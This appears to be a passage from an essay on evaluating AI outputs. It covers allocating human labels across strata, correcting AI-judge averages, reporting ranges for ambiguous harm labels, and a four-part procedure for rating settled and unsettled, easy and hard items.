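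The gain also depends on how accurately the items can be sorted. Suppose that a detector flags 20% of the items, but only 40% of the flagged items are ambiguous, twice the rate for items chosen at random. The remaining ambiguous items make up 15% of the unflagged group. If the average human–AI difference is the same for ambiguous and complex items, the residual spreads become 0.82 for the flagged group and 0.59 for the unflagged group. The best split is about 77 labels for the flagged group and 223 for the unflagged group, which cuts the variance by only 2% compared with the proportional split. Most of the available signals are weak, so a developer should measure the spread in a small pilot before moving labels away from the proportional split.

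#### What the correction leaves unsolved

The correction moves the AI average towards the raters' judgments, so it can't remove the bias from an unrepresentative panel. On complex items, unqualified raters could make an accurate AI average worse.

The correction also treats a single human rating as the true score, so it has the same problems as forced choice, as Guerdan and colleagues point out. An average can also hide disagreement, since a score of 3 could mean that everyone gave a 3 or that half gave a 1 and half gave a 5. Because the method corrects only the average, it doesn't show which individual scores are wrong. It is therefore useful for comparing two models but doesn't supply better rewards for training on particular replies.

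For yes-or-no labels, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead of forcing every ambiguous item into a category. If 300 of 1,000 replies are clearly harmful, 550 are clearly harmless and 150 are ambiguous, the share of harmful replies is between 30% and 45%. To avoid reviewing all 1,000 replies, people can check a random sample for ambiguity and use it to correct an estimate based on disagreement between models, much as prediction-powered inference corrects an average. If many items are ambiguous, the range may be too wide to be useful, but a single figure would be misleading.

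### A procedure for the four kinds of item

These results suggest a different treatment for each cell of the table that sorts items by whether they have a settled answer and how much work they take to judge:

| Item | Treatment | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Settled, little work | Automated checking | Tested |
| Settled, much work | AI judge, with expert or assisted review of uncertain cases | Tested mainly on fact checks |
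| Not settled, little work | Representative panel, reported as a distribution | Inferred |
| Not settled, much work | Clarify the criteria and split the task first | Clarifying tested on one task; splitting inferred |

Before sorting items, a developer should have several qualified people rate a small random sample and discuss why they disagree. Nakamura and colleagues recommend starting this way, then using disagreement between models to find more texts for people to review. This first round is meant to test the instructions, because a disagreement caused by vague wording doesn't need a panel.

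The clarifying step was tried on one of the study's 14 tasks, which asked whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics. The revised instructions added clearer definitions, rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three students, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models came close to that. Two small older models got worse, perhaps because they couldn't follow the longer instructions.

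That is a large improvement, but the three students had rewritten the instructions themselves and had rated the same texts before, so other raters might gain less. Nakamura and colleagues also warn that a rule such as "mark every unclear case as no" would raise agreement while making the labels less valid.

For settled items that take little work, the developer can use a program where an exact rule exists, such as a word limit, and an AI judge elsewhere. AI judges do well on many but not all such items, so a small random sample should still go to people.

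A strong AI judge that has recently passed tests on similar material is the first choice for settled items that take a lot of work. The uncertain cases can go to an expert, or to a trained reviewer who sees the evidence the AI judge found but not its verdict. The fact-checking experiments support this arrangement, but the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that the benefit may be disappearing for ordinary factual statements. Sending people only the uncertain cases also misses the AI judge's confident mistakes, which can be caught only by randomly checking the remaining items.

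For short items on which people disagree, the developer should recruit raters who represent the intended users, let them mark every answer they find reasonable, and report the distribution of their answers. For the joke, the developer would report that 60% accept it and 40% don't, with a margin of error. A separate panel for every item would be far too expensive, so the developer could have panels rate a sample of each type of item, train an AI judge to predict the distribution, and check its predictions against new panels. The reason for using people here is that a representative sample can measure how judgments are distributed among users. None of these studies compares this approach with keeping the AI grade.

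A long report built on conflicting sources should not go straight to a panel, because few people would read it carefully and their votes would mix factual mistakes with differences of judgement. The developer can first state the report's purpose and the standard that applies, then have an AI judge or an expert check the quotations and figures separately. A smaller question, such as which of two sources deserves more weight, can go to experts, or to a representative panel if the answer depends on values. Splitting the evaluation this way is plausible, but a person should approve the parts because an automatic split can go badly wrong, as GPT-5-mini's irrelevant subtasks about weeds and cats show.

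Some items will end up in the wrong cell, so the developer can draw a random sample from each cell, using the residual spread to decide how many labels each cell needs, and collect more than one rating for some of the items. Rating the same item several times is an inefficient way to estimate an average, but it shows whether people disagree. If qualified raters keep disagreeing about items marked as settled, the developer should review the instructions before paying for more ratings.
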